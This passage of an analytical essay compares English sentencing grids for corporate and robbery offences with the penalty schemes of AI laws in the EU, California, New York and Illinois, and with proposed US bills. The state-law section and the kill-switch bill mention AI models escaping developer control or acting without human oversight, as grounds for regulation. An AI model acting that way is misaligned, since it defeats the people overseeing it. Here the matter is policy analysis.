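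Whirlpool pleaded guilty. The trial judge found low culpability because the company had sensible safety systems and did not fall far short of the standard. Death was possible but unlikely, because the factory was not in production and fewer than a dozen people were on site. That put the case in harm category 3. The judge nevertheless took a starting point of £1.2 million and fined the company £700,000. The Court of Appeal accepted the categories but recalculated the fine.

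| Stage | Figure reached |
|---|---|
| Starting point for a large company, low culpability, harm category 3 | £35,000 |
| Increase because the breach caused a death | About £250,000 |
| Increase for a turnover of about £700 million | £500,000 |
| Reduction for strong mitigation | £450,000 |
| Review of the company's finances | No change |
| Reduction of a third for the guilty plea | £300,000 |

The court raised the figure about sevenfold because of the death, but only doubled it for the company's size. It went past the next harm category's starting point of £100,000 to the top of that category's range, because recent sentencing policy has treated a death as a reason for a substantial increase. If the platform had fallen without hurting Dalley, the court would have had far less reason to go above £35,000, so a fine can still depend heavily on luck even under a guideline about risk.

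At the review, Whirlpool pointed to its poor profitability, having lost £165 million before tax in 2015. The court did not lower the fine, because the loss came from two exceptional items, one of them a product recall. The company had an underlying profit and about £550 million in assets, and its directors' pay had not suffered.

### Corporate manslaughter

When a death results from much worse failings, prosecutors can charge the organisation with corporate manslaughter under a 2007 Act. Every such case involves very serious harm and culpability, so the Sentencing Council's guideline has only two categories of seriousness. To choose between them, the court asks how foreseeable serious injury was, how far the organisation fell short of the proper standard, how common such breaches were in the organisation, and whether anyone else died or nearly died.

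The starting points for fines on a large organisation are £7.5 million in category A and £5 million in category B, and the highest range reaches £20 million. For a micro organisation, they are £450,000 and £300,000. The Sentencing Council says that these fines are not an attempt to value a human life. Courts should ordinarily also make a publicity order, which requires the organisation to announce its conviction, for instance on its website.

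### Companies too large for the tables

In all these tables, the largest band starts at a turnover of £50 million. The top starting point for a health and safety offence, £4 million, is 8 per cent of that turnover, but only 0.04 per cent of a turnover of £10 billion. Even the top of the range, £10 million, is only 0.1 per cent of the larger turnover, and a fine of that size would hardly make an impression on shareholders.

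The 2015 guideline covers very large organisations in one sentence. If turnover "very greatly exceeds" the threshold for a large organisation, it "may be necessary" to go outside the range. The Council did not define a very large organisation or give figures for one.

The Court of Appeal had already faced the problem in June 2015, under a similar guideline for environmental offences. Thames Water had released untreated sewage into a brook running through a nature reserve. The company had a turnover of £1.9 billion and an annual profit of £346 million, according to the National Law Review. According to Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal supports major increases in environmental fines* (2015), the trial judge multiplied the figures for large companies by five to reach a fine of £250,000. The fine was about 0.01 per cent of turnover.

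The Court of Appeal rejected this "mechanistic" method but said it would have upheld a much higher fine. It also declined to treat a turnover above £150 million as the test for a very large organisation, because it would usually be obvious which organisations were very large. It said judges should instead apply the general principles of sentencing, considering the seriousness of the offence, the purposes of punishment and the offender's means. For companies that had offended negligently before, the court wanted fines large enough to have "a material impact on the finances of the company as a whole" (quoted by Reed Smith). For the worst cases, it contemplated fines of up to 100 per cent of a year's profit, according to Kingsley Napley (2015).

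Thames Water returned to the Court of Appeal in 2019 over another spill. A pump had failed, staff knew about the alarms but did not act immediately, and 82,000 litres of sewage reached a brook and killed fish. The company argued that the judge had not gone through the guideline step by step. The court upheld the £2 million fine, as IEMA's *Thames Water appeal against £2m fine dismissed* (2019) reports.

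The court applied the same approach to health and safety in 2021. Places for People Homes, a not-for-profit organisation, had exposed workers to vibrating tools for five years, and five of them developed chronic injuries. It had a turnover of about £290 million and assets of £3 billion. According to Pinsent Masons' *Very large organisations could see fines for health and safety offences double*, the trial judge started at £540,000, raised the fine to £1 million for the number of workers at risk and the actual injuries, and doubled it to £2 million for the organisation's size. The figure then fell to £1.25 million for mitigation, to £900,000 for the effect on the people the organisation served, and to £600,000 for the guilty plea.

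The Court of Appeal approved the doubling but cut the final fine to £400,000 because the judge had not given enough weight to the organisation's work supporting vulnerable people. It also held that there is no "bright dividing line" between large and very large organisations, and that a larger company may need a larger fine. According to Green and Mallon, the judgment means that the starting points for large organisations do not apply to very large ones, but that courts should take those figures and increase them until the fine is proportionate. The two instructions are hard to reconcile, and in practice judges seem to follow the second.

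Four health and safety cases show how much difference size has made:

| Company | Approximate turnover | Figure before the increase for size | Figure after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places for People Homes | £290 million | £1 million | £2 million |
| Whirlpool | £700 million | £250,000 | £500,000 |
| Nestlé | £1.6 billion | £500,000 | £1 million |
| Tata Steel | £4 billion | £1.1 million | £2.4 million |

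Each increase was roughly twofold, although Tata Steel's turnover was about 14 times that of Places for People. Nestlé's increase also took account of an earlier conviction over a fatal accident, so size contributed less to it than the table suggests. Nestlé's final fine was £640,000, or 0.04 per cent of turnover. Places for People, a much smaller organisation with a charitable purpose, paid about 0.14 per cent.

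These are only four cases, and courts can go further. The judge in Tata Steel increased the fine further at the review because senior managers had paid too little attention to day-to-day safety. Green, Mallon and Patel (2024), in *Very large organisations and regulatory offending*, write that the classification can multiply a fine by three or four. Still, the courts have rejected arithmetic in principle, but in practice they have come close to a rule of doubling. Doubling the top starting point would give £8 million, or 0.08 per cent of a £10 billion turnover.

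### The dispute over a formula

The Environment Agency, which prosecutes polluters in England, asked the Sentencing Council for more and clearer guidance on very large organisations. The Council's *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines 2024* (2024) records that most of the Agency's cases against such organisations were by then ending in magistrates' courts rather than the Crown Court. The Council agreed that courts should not routinely have to look up case law to apply a guideline, and proposed adding the Court of Appeal's principles to the text.

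Several respondents to the consultation wanted a definition of a "very large" organisation. One suggested borrowing the tax authority's threshold of £20 million in taxable profits, and another suggested using the number of employees, turnover or profit. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland asked health and safety lawyers and found that judges and court centres differed considerably in which organisations they treated as very large. It warned that without more tangible guidance there would be "wildly differing" fines, though it would accept an explanation of why there was no threshold.

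The Criminal Bar Association opposed a fixed threshold. It argued that if the Council set one at £300 million, someone would then have to decide how to treat companies far above it. This is a good argument against adding another band, but a weaker one against a percentage of turnover, because the fine would keep rising with the company's turnover. A percentage would treat low-margin and high-margin businesses alike, but courts already correct for that when they step back to review the fine.

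Lawyers and regulators also disagreed about where the calculation should begin. The Health and Safety Lawyers' Association called turnover a "blunt instrument" and wanted courts to start from the figures for large companies, as the court had done for Whirlpool. The Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive wanted courts to consider higher fines from the outset. The Agency pointed out that a £5 million fine affects a company with a turnover of £200 million far more than one with a turnover of £4 billion.

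The regulators largely won that point. In the version in force since 1 June 2025, courts "should consider fines outside the range for large companies". The old text said only that this might be necessary. The Sentencing Council included no threshold or formula, and the new text expressly rules out reaching the sentence "by merely applying a mathematical formula" to the figures for large organisations. The court must consider seriousness, the purposes of sentencing and the organisation's finances, and make the fine large enough to bring home the need to comply. The Council also added the wording to the corporate manslaughter guideline, as the Criminal Bar Association had suggested. The fine tables have not changed since 2016, so inflation has reduced the real value of the fines.

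Lawyers disagree about how much the amendment matters. Kevin Bridges, a regulatory lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Very large organisations’ face higher fines under Sentencing Council guidance*, thinks starting points could rise significantly. Gowling WLG's *Very large organisations sentencing guidelines* argues that the change mostly codifies what judges already did. The Council expected minimal impact, with higher fines possible in a small number of cases. Its forecast seems more likely, since the new text directs judges more firmly towards higher fines but gives them no figure to aim for.

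## Has grading made sentences consistent and proportionate?

The research suggests that guidelines have made sentencing in England and Wales somewhat more consistent, but also that a grid can raise sentences unintentionally. The Sentencing Council expected its robbery guideline to leave sentence levels about the same, but they rose as soon as it came into force.

### The rise in robbery sentences

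The Council commissioned the University of Leicester to study the guideline's effects. In *Assessing the impact and implementation of the Sentencing Council's Robbery Definitive Guideline* (2019), Carline, Palmer and colleagues used national court records from 2005 to 2017 and scored the severity of every sentence from 0 for a discharge to 100 for 20 years in prison. They then forecast the range in which sentences would probably have fallen without the new guideline. They also interviewed 26 judges and analysed 650 forms that judges filled in after sentencing robbers between November 2016 and April 2017, a response rate of about 48 per cent.

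The average prison sentence, before any reduction for a guilty plea, rose from five years in 2015 to five years and four months in the guideline's first 12 months. Sentences had been getting longer since 2007, but in those 12 months severity jumped above the forecast range.

The judges' forms suggest that the main reason was the rule placing robbers who produce a knife or gun in culpability A. The previous guideline normally put a robber who threatened someone with a weapon in the middle of three levels of seriousness. Judges placed 40 per cent of street robberies in culpability A, where the lowest starting point is four years, but only 8 per cent in the highest harm category. A robber had produced a knife in a quarter of the cases, and doing so was associated with an extra 18 months in prison after the researchers allowed for other factors.

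Carline and colleagues suggest two further causes. The guideline named serious psychological harm for the first time, and judges found it in about a third of robberies in homes. Judges also recorded mitigating factors in 65 per cent of street robberies, down from 73 per cent. The new guideline had dropped several of these factors, such as peer pressure and peripheral involvement.

The size of the rise is less certain. For street robbery alone, the forms show an increase of eight months, to four years and 11 months. But sentences on the later forms averaged seven months longer than those in the court records, compared with two months longer on the earlier forms, which could account for five of the eight months. The number of adults sentenced for robbery also fell from 3,900 in 2014 to 2,800 in 2017. If the drop was mostly in minor cases, the average would have risen anyway, though such a gradual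 change would not easily explain a sudden jump in April 2016.

A paper for the Sentencing Council in February 2021 said that the Council may have been wrong to believe that robberies with knives and guns already received the toughest sentences. The Council could have moved the knife factor to a lower category or reduced the figures in the grid. The paper said either change would be hard to defend, because most people would think that a knife makes a robbery very serious. It also said that critics could accuse the Council of ignoring its own evaluations if it did nothing.

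The Sentencing Council (2021) decided to keep monitoring the guideline rather than revise it. According to its minutes, the guideline was working well and the most serious cases, involving firearms and knives, should receive the highest sentences. That may be right, but the Council was defending an increase it had not planned.

In the Sentencing Council's *Research to support the development of a robbery sentencing guideline*, one participant warned that an offender needed to meet only one of several criteria to fall into culpability A. An AI grid could have the same problem. If ignoring an internal warning were enough to put a developer in the top category, prosecutors could argue for that category in almost every case, because large developers probably have an email raising concerns about most of their products.

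### Higher fines for large companies

With health and safety offences, by contrast, the Council did want higher penalties, at least for large organisations. The Sentencing Council compared fines in the ten months from January 2015 with those in the first ten months of the guideline. The average fine for an organisation rose from £40,500 to £221,700, and the median from £12,000 to £60,000. The Council also looked at 290 prosecutions over a longer period, mostly by the Health and Safety Executive, to see how the change varied with size:

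| Size of organisation | Median fine before | Median fine after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro and small | £20,100 | £45,200 | 2.2 |
| Medium | £20,000 | £100,000 | 5 |
| Large and very large | £25,000 | £370,800 | 15 |

Before the guideline, a large company was typically fined little more than a small one. Afterwards it paid about eight times as much. This is a big improvement if a fine should reflect what the offender can afford.

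The Sentencing Council had not expected fines to rise for small firms, and the smallest can still lose the largest share of their turnover. For the most serious combination of harm and culpability, the starting point is 12.5 per cent of turnover for a firm with a turnover of £2 million, compared with 8 per cent for one with £50 million. The Council knew this in 2015, but it thought that fines low enough to equalise the shares would not punish or deter the smallest firms. It also wanted to keep an older principle that a fine for an offence causing death should seldom be less than £100,000.

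Some of the increase may have other causes. Magistrates gained the power to impose unlimited fines in March 2015, and the later cases may have been more serious, but neither explanation seems enough to explain a fifteenfold rise among large companies. The average also depends on which cases are counted. The British Safety Council's *Why we all need coaxing out from behind the sofa in 2023* gives the Health and Safety Executive's estimate for 2017/18 as £147,000 per conviction, which is well below the Sentencing Council's figure but still far above £40,500.

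There is much less evidence on appeals. The Court of Appeal allowed three of the five appeals that the Council examined from the year before the guideline, and two of the seven from the year after. The Council suggests that a clear step-by-step process may have made sentencing more consistent, but acknowledges that the sample is too small for a firm conclusion. Even a real fall in successful appeals would be ambiguous. The companies mostly argued that their fines were manifestly excessive, and that is harder to argue when the fine comes from a published table, whether or not the table sets the right fines.

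The Council also read judges' remarks in 53 cases against organisations. Whenever a judge gave enough detail to check, the starting point matched the categories chosen. This shows that judges were following the guideline, but not that two judges would have chosen the same categories for the same company.

The Council also did not ask whether higher fines made workplaces safer, as the barrister Austin Welch points out in *Fit for purpose*. This is a serious omission because deterrence is one of the main arguments for large corporate fines. Anyone proposing large fines for AI companies should be wary of citing the guideline as proof that such fines work.

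### Do judges agree with each other?

Carline and colleagues also asked each judge they interviewed to sentence one of two imaginary robbers. The first was a taxi passenger who held a knife under the driver's chin, headbutted him three times and took £70. Every judge given this case chose the same cell in the table of harm and culpability. The second committed a robbery in a home. Only a little over half of the judges given this case chose the expected cell, although all of them imposed sentences of between four and six years.

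The knife made the taxi case easy to classify. When the Council tested its draft guideline on 36 judges in 2014, the judges also agreed fairly well when the facts were clear-cut, but less well on matters of degree. In one case, some thought a young victim had suffered "serious" psychological harm and others only "some". Those who chose "serious" tended to give sentences between six months and two and a half years longer than the real one. Disputes about AI companies would probably involve many matters of degree, such as how far a firm's testing fell short.

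Imaginary cases are a small and artificial test, so criminologists have also looked for consistency in real sentences. In *Enhancing Consistency in Sentencing* (2014), Jose Pina-Sánchez and Robin Linacre studied the 2011 assault guideline using forms that Crown Court judges had filled in. They measured consistency in three ways. First, they tested how well the legal factors in a case predicted sentence length, since those factors should predict it better if judges are treating them alike. Second, they measured how widely actual sentences varied around the predictions. Third, they matched cases with the same recorded features and compared the sentences.

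Roberts and Pina-Sánchez (2025), in *From Principles to Populism*, count this study among the evidence for a modest improvement in consistency. They also cite a 2015 study by Pina-Sánchez, which found an improvement for every offence it covered, and a 2021 study with similar results. In a survey of sentencers that the Council published in 2021, almost 90 per cent said guidelines had improved consistency, and three quarters said they had improved fairness.

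I would trust the direction of these findings more than their size, partly because the judges supplied the data. A judge who has already decided on a long sentence may tick the box for serious harm to justify it, which makes the sentence look more predictable than it was. *Mind the step* (Pina-Sánchez, Li and Brunton-Smith, 2020) also criticises earlier evaluations for leaving the guidelines' sequence of steps out of their statistical analysis. That could matter a good deal, because a factor that moves a case to another cell works differently from one that adjusts the sentence within a cell.

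Sentencing can become more consistent overall while courts still treat particular groups unequally. Roberts and Pina-Sánchez describe a 2020 study of drug offences in which the odds of immediate imprisonment were 40 per cent higher for Black offenders than for white ones, after allowing for many of the factors judges must consider. Later research found such gaps were largely confined to drug offences and had shrunk by a factor of about 3.5 over a decade. The Council has added warnings about disparities to some guidelines, but nobody has yet tested whether the warnings helped.

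### The argument over sentence inflation

Critics have blamed guidelines for a much wider increase in punishment. The average prison sentence grew by 47 per cent between 1999 and 2017, according to *Have The England and Wales Guidelines Affected Sentencing Severity* (Pina-Sánchez, Gosling and colleagues, 2019). The paper sets out an argument by Rob Allen, who wrote a critical report on the Council in 2016. Sentencing can become more consistent because lenient judges become harsher, harsh judges become more lenient, or both. If more become harsher, the average sentence rises. Other critics worry that guidelines concentrate so much on the offence that courts neglect the offender's personal circumstances.

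Some evidence supports the second concern. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire studied robbery and several other offences for the Council and found that the stepped approach may emphasise aggravating factors more than mitigating ones. They recommended an extra step at which the court would review the sentence with mitigation in mind, as New Law Journal's *Sentencing and demographics insights published* (2023) reports.

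Pina-Sánchez and colleagues asked 21 magistrates to compare pairs of sentences and say which was more severe. They used the answers to put fines, community orders and prison terms on one scale, then examined how severity changed around the introduction of seven guidelines. Sentences had become more severe, but the rise began before the guidelines, and the researchers found no conclusive evidence that the guidelines were responsible.

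The Council's own review, *Estimating the changes in sentencing severity and requirements for prison places associated with the Council's guidelines* (Isaac, 2021), covered 76 offences. Severity did not change for 45 of them, rose for 21 and fell for ten. The guidelines were associated with about 900 extra prison places a year, roughly 1 per cent of the prison population, and robbery accounted for about 500 of these. Both estimates are very rough, with ranges of zero to 1,700 for the total and 100 to 800 for robbery.

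These figures count against the claim that guidelines caused most of the increase in punishment. But when guidelines changed the use of prison in ways the Council had not expected, they nearly always increased it. Prison sentences became more severe for seven offences, and the Council clearly had not expected this for six of them. They became less severe for three, and none of those falls was clearly unexpected.

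Isaac does not claim that guidelines caused any of these changes. A new guideline takes effect in every court on the same day, so researchers have no control group of courts without it. Forecasting from earlier trends helps, but it cannot rule out the effect of a change in policing or prosecution at about the same time. It also fails for rare offences because there are too few cases. The Council had ten corporate manslaughter cases from before its guideline and six from after, and could say only that fines may have risen. Convictions over serious AI harm would probably be at least as rare, so it could take many years to find out whether a sentencing grid for them was working.

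Roberts and Pina-Sánchez estimate that sentences became 62 per cent more severe between 2005 and 2024, while the offences before the courts became only 8 per cent more serious. They call most of the difference true inflation. However, they measured seriousness by the mix of offence types and counted robbery as a single type, so the measure would not have detected an increase in robbers carrying knives. They checked two other possible explanations and found that repeat offenders made up a smaller share of those convicted and that guilty pleas were almost as common as before.

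They conclude that the guidelines as a whole, with a few exceptions, did not inflate the prison population but also failed to prevent its rise. Both findings follow from the Council's practice of basing most of its figures on existing sentences. If those sentences have been drifting upwards, a new grid will tend to keep them at the higher level. Transform Justice, the charity that published Allen's report, complained that the Council did not reset sentences according to their cost and effectiveness.

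### Consistent sentences can still be disproportionate

The law on murder shows that starting points can be easy to apply and still rank cases badly. Parliament, rather than the Council, set the starting points for the minimum time a murderer must spend in prison. Roberts and Pina-Sánchez give the example of a man who takes a knife from his own kitchen, walks next door and kills his neighbour. His starting point is 25 years, but it would be 15 if he had picked up a knife in the neighbour's kitchen instead. Bringing a knife may show more planning, but it is difficult to see how that could justify ten more years when the intention and the death are the same.

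Judges could apply this rule with perfect consistency, and that would be a success by the measure used in every consistency study described above. The inflation studies are similarly limited because they measure how far sentences have moved since a chosen year, such as 2005. As Roberts and Pina-Sánchez acknowledge, sentences may already have been too high then.

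## How do AI laws scale their penalties now?

English law has no maximum fine for a health and safety offence, but the Sentencing Council publishes a starting point for each combination of harm and culpability. The main AI laws set maximum penalties but no starting points, and leave regulators or courts to choose an amount below the maximum. The European Union gives them a list of factors to consider, while three American states give them little guidance beyond the word "severity". The maximum depends on which duty a company broke, how big it is or whether it has offended before, but none of these laws bases it on how much harm the company did.

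### The EU AI Act

Chapter XII of the EU AI Act sets three penalty tiers. The top tier covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The middle tier covers breaches of most other duties of companies that develop, import, distribute or deploy AI systems, and the lowest covers giving false or incomplete information to the authorities. The maximum fine in each tier is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized enterprises.

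In 2026 the European Union amended the Act and extended the gentler rule to small mid-caps, which are companies that have slightly outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise. The extension does not apply to banned practices. For three companies of different sizes, the maximum fines are as follows:

| Breach | Fixed sum and percentage | Small company, turnover €40m | Small mid-cap, turnover €100m | Large company, turnover €10bn |
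|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35m or 7% | €2.8m | €35m | €700m |
| Most other duties | €15m or 3% | €1.2m | €3m | €300m |
| False information | €7.5m or 1% | €400,000 | €1m | €100m |

The small mid-cap could lose 35 per cent of its turnover for a banned practice, five times the share that either of the other companies could lose. An authority would probably not impose that much, since the Act requires penalties to be proportionate. Still, fixed sums create sudden jumps between size bands, as the English fine tables do.

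Authorities consider ten factors in Article 99 when they choose a fine below the maximum. Several concern harm, including the gravity and duration of the breach, its consequences, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. Others concern culpability, such as whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and how responsible it was given the technical and organisational measures it had in place. Authorities also consider the company's size and market share, any profit from the breach, its cooperation, whether it reported the breach and what it did to help the people affected.

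An English judge would recognise nearly all of these factors. But the Act has no categories, weights or starting points, so an authority knows what to consider but not how large the fine should be in a typical case. National authorities impose most of the fines, and two authorities could weigh the same facts quite differently. The Sentencing Council's grids exist largely to prevent such inconsistency.

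The duty breached determines the tier, so harm can only move a fine up or down within it. Suppose a private hospital group ignores the instructions for a high-risk diagnostic system and several patients die. Under the deployer duties, its maximum fine would be 3 per cent of turnover. A company that ran a social scoring scheme and caused little measurable harm could be fined up to 7 per cent. Legislators presumably judged the banned practices worse in themselves, much as the Sentencing Council decided that producing a knife puts a robber in the top culpability category whatever injury follows.

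Much of the middle tier has no practical effect yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, so the hospital group could not yet receive that fine. As of December 2026, the main duties in this tier that companies can already break are the transparency rules, such as the requirement that people can tell when they are dealing with an AI system.

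### General-purpose models under the EU Act

A separate provision covers developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission imposes these fines itself, and Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* dates this power from 2 August 2026.

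The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Under Article 99, by contrast, fault is one of the factors that affect the amount of the fine. For strict liability offences, an English court considers fault only when it sets the fine.

Article 101 has a much shorter list of factors. The Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality, and any commitments the developer has made, including under an official code of practice. The list omits the number of victims and the damage to them, though the Commission could probably count both as part of gravity. Article 101 also does not lower the maximum fine for small companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could face a fine of €15 million, although proportionality should rule that out.

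A developer whose negligence contributed to hundreds of deaths would therefore face the same maximum fine as one that negligently failed to hand over a document. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that maximum is €300 million. This leaves plenty of room to distinguish the two cases, but the Act doesn't indicate where in that range either fine should fall.

The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, power to fine companies over certain AI systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. The AI Office applies the tiers and factors in Article 99, but the EU AI Act's *Article 75c* also lets it impose a daily payment on a company that defies an order or obstructs an investigation. The limit is 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover, which is about €1.4 million a day for a company with an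 annual turnover of €10 billion. These payments are meant to make a company comply, so they grow with the length of the delay, regardless of the harm it causes.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws about frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor of Illinois signed a third law on 6 July 2026 (Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

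*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, applies its main penalties only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but the penalty section does not cover them.

A large developer is liable to a penalty if it:

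- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework, the published plan for managing catastrophic risks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also penalizes failure to hire an independent auditor each year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires these audits. The auditor must report any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. These findings could eventually help measure culpability as well as compliance.

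| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1m | $3m | $3m |
| Penalty for not filing a disclosure statement | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Start of the main duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for disclosure statements; January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the amount depends on the "severity of the violation". None of the laws defines severity, which could mean how bad the omission was, what harm followed or how much the company knew. Section 63 of the English Sentencing Code at least specifies two factors, culpability and harm.

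The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

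This definition determines what developers must plan for and helps determine which incidents they must report, but it doesn't directly affect the penalty. A Californian developer that conceals an incident in which 60 people died faces the same $1 million maximum penalty as one that publishes its framework a month late. A court would surely treat the concealment as more severe, but it could not impose more than $1 million for that violation.

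The number of violations may matter more than the maximum penalty for each. If a developer breaks the same promise in its framework in each of 20 model releases, the attorney general might claim one penalty or 20, because the laws do not specify how to count violations. In New York and Illinois, a "subsequent" violation could triple the penalty, but neither state specifies whether a court must already have ruled on an earlier one. English courts avoid part of this problem because the statutory reason for a heavier sentence is an earlier conviction rather than earlier conduct.

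Fault has a small, explicit role. California and Illinois exempt a developer's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. A developer could point to a deployer's mistakes, for instance, but the section has no method for dividing the blame.

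Penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks can favour those that promise less. A developer that promises thorough testing and falls slightly short has committed a violation, but one that promises much less and keeps its word may not have, even if a disaster follows. The laws limit this problem by listing subjects that every framework must address, and publication exposes weak promises to criticism. An English court, however, would hold both developers to the same external standard.

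All these penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that makes $10 billion a year, about the same share of revenue as Thames Water's £250,000 fine. Even for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold, it is 0.2 per cent.

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws set higher maximum penalties. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for much lower penalties. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law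 firm's critique, says the resulting penalty structure "satisfies no one".

The Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University argues that the three laws together move American regulation towards something like the EU's AI Act. That may be true of the duties, but the penalties remain far apart. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined about $300 million under Article 101, which is 300 times the American maximum for a first violation. The state penalties could still matter if a public lawsuit over safety damaged a company's reputation.

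### Data protection fines

Data protection law comes closer to the English grid than any of these AI laws, and it already applies to AI systems that use personal data. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority used it to fine Luka, which makes the Replika companion chatbot, €5 million.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* in 2023. The UK Information Commissioner's *Data Protection Fining Guidance* (2024) uses a similar method. Both begin with the legal maximum for the duty broken. In the UK, this is the higher of £17.5 million and 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of the basic principles, and the higher of £8.7 million and 2 per cent for many other breaches.

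The regulator next decides how serious the breach was and takes a share of the maximum:

| Seriousness | Share of the legal maximum |
|---|---|
| Low | Up to 10% |
| Medium | 10% to 20% |
| High | 20% to 100% |

For smaller companies, the regulator then reduces the figure according to turnover. It adjusts for aggravating and mitigating factors, such as previous breaches and efforts to limit the damage, and checks that the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. This final check resembles an English court's review of the fine it has calculated for a company.

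Suppose a British recruitment firm with a turnover of £30 million gives an AI assistant access to its files so that it can answer applicants' questions. Nobody tests what the assistant will reveal. For several months it gives strangers details of thousands of applicants' medical conditions. The Commissioner might calculate the fine like this:

| Stage | Decision | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | Breach of the security principle; £17.5m is more than 4% of turnover | £17.5m |
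| Seriousness | High, because of the health data, the number of people and the negligence; 40% chosen | £7m |
| Turnover | Range of 2% to 10% for a turnover of £10m to £50m; 6% chosen | £420,000 |
| Mitigation | Reduction of 20% for a quick repair and help for those affected | £336,000 |
| Final check | No change | £336,000 |

The fine is about 1.1 per cent of turnover. The percentages within each range are illustrative, and the Commissioner could reasonably choose others. With the same 6 per cent adjustment for turnover, the fine for a high-seriousness breach could be anywhere from £210,000 to £1.05 million before mitigation. That is a fivefold range, compared with roughly fourfold in the most serious cell of the English health and safety table for large companies.

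The method works better than the English one for very large companies. If the recruitment firm had a turnover of £10 billion, the legal maximum would be £400 million and the same 40 per cent would give £160 million. The top English health and safety starting point is only £8 million, even after the usual doubling for size. Regulators normally count a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking, so a small AI developer with a wealthy parent would risk a much larger fine under this method than under the English fine tables.

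However, the seriousness score mixes harm and culpability. It depends on how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, how sensitive the data was, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. A careless leak of a million records and a deliberate misuse of a hundred could both count as highly serious, and the table would not show how much of the fine was due to harm and how much to culpability. Under an English grid, a company can dispute the harm and culpability findings separately.

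The method also covers only misuse of personal data. If the recruitment firm's assistant had instead given a caller dangerous advice about medication, without misusing anyone's data, the Commissioner could not have fined the firm.

### The position in the United Kingdom

The UK has no statute that sets penalties for AI. Regulators and prosecutors rely on general laws, so the penalty depends on the kind of activity in which the harm occurs. If an AI system controlling a factory conveyor injures a worker, a court can apply the health and safety sentencing guideline. If the same model leaks medical records, the Information Commissioner can apply the data protection fining guidance. The same mistake by the same developer might bring no penalty if it happens in an activity that no regulator supervises.

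### Two American bills

Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed much heavier penalties. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model that was causing catastrophic harm. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists loss of control among the emergencies that could justify an order.

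A company without the required shutdown capability could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that failed to comply with a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The higher penalty broadly tracks culpability, because a company that receives an order and keeps its model running usually does so knowingly. It also tracks harm to some extent, since the government would issue an order only in an emergency. Fining a company for each day of defiance seems sensible when the danger is continuing.

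The maximums would not vary with the company's size. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's announcement, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*, the bill would generally apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. At $20 million a day, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days, while one with annual revenue of $10 billion would owe a full year's revenue after 500 days. Such a penalty is meant to make companies comply, and both would probably do so long before then.

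The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has a very different design. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Developing such a system would be an offence whether or not it had hurt anyone, with a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison.

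Twenty years is also the top of the English range for the worst professionally planned robberies. But a statutory maximum is a poor guide to the sentence in an ordinary case. Someone who knowingly built a dangerous system might deserve a very different term from someone who misjudged whether a model had a forbidden trait. If the bill became law, the US Sentencing Commission could distinguish between such cases in its advisory guidelines for federal judges, but neither bill has been enacted.

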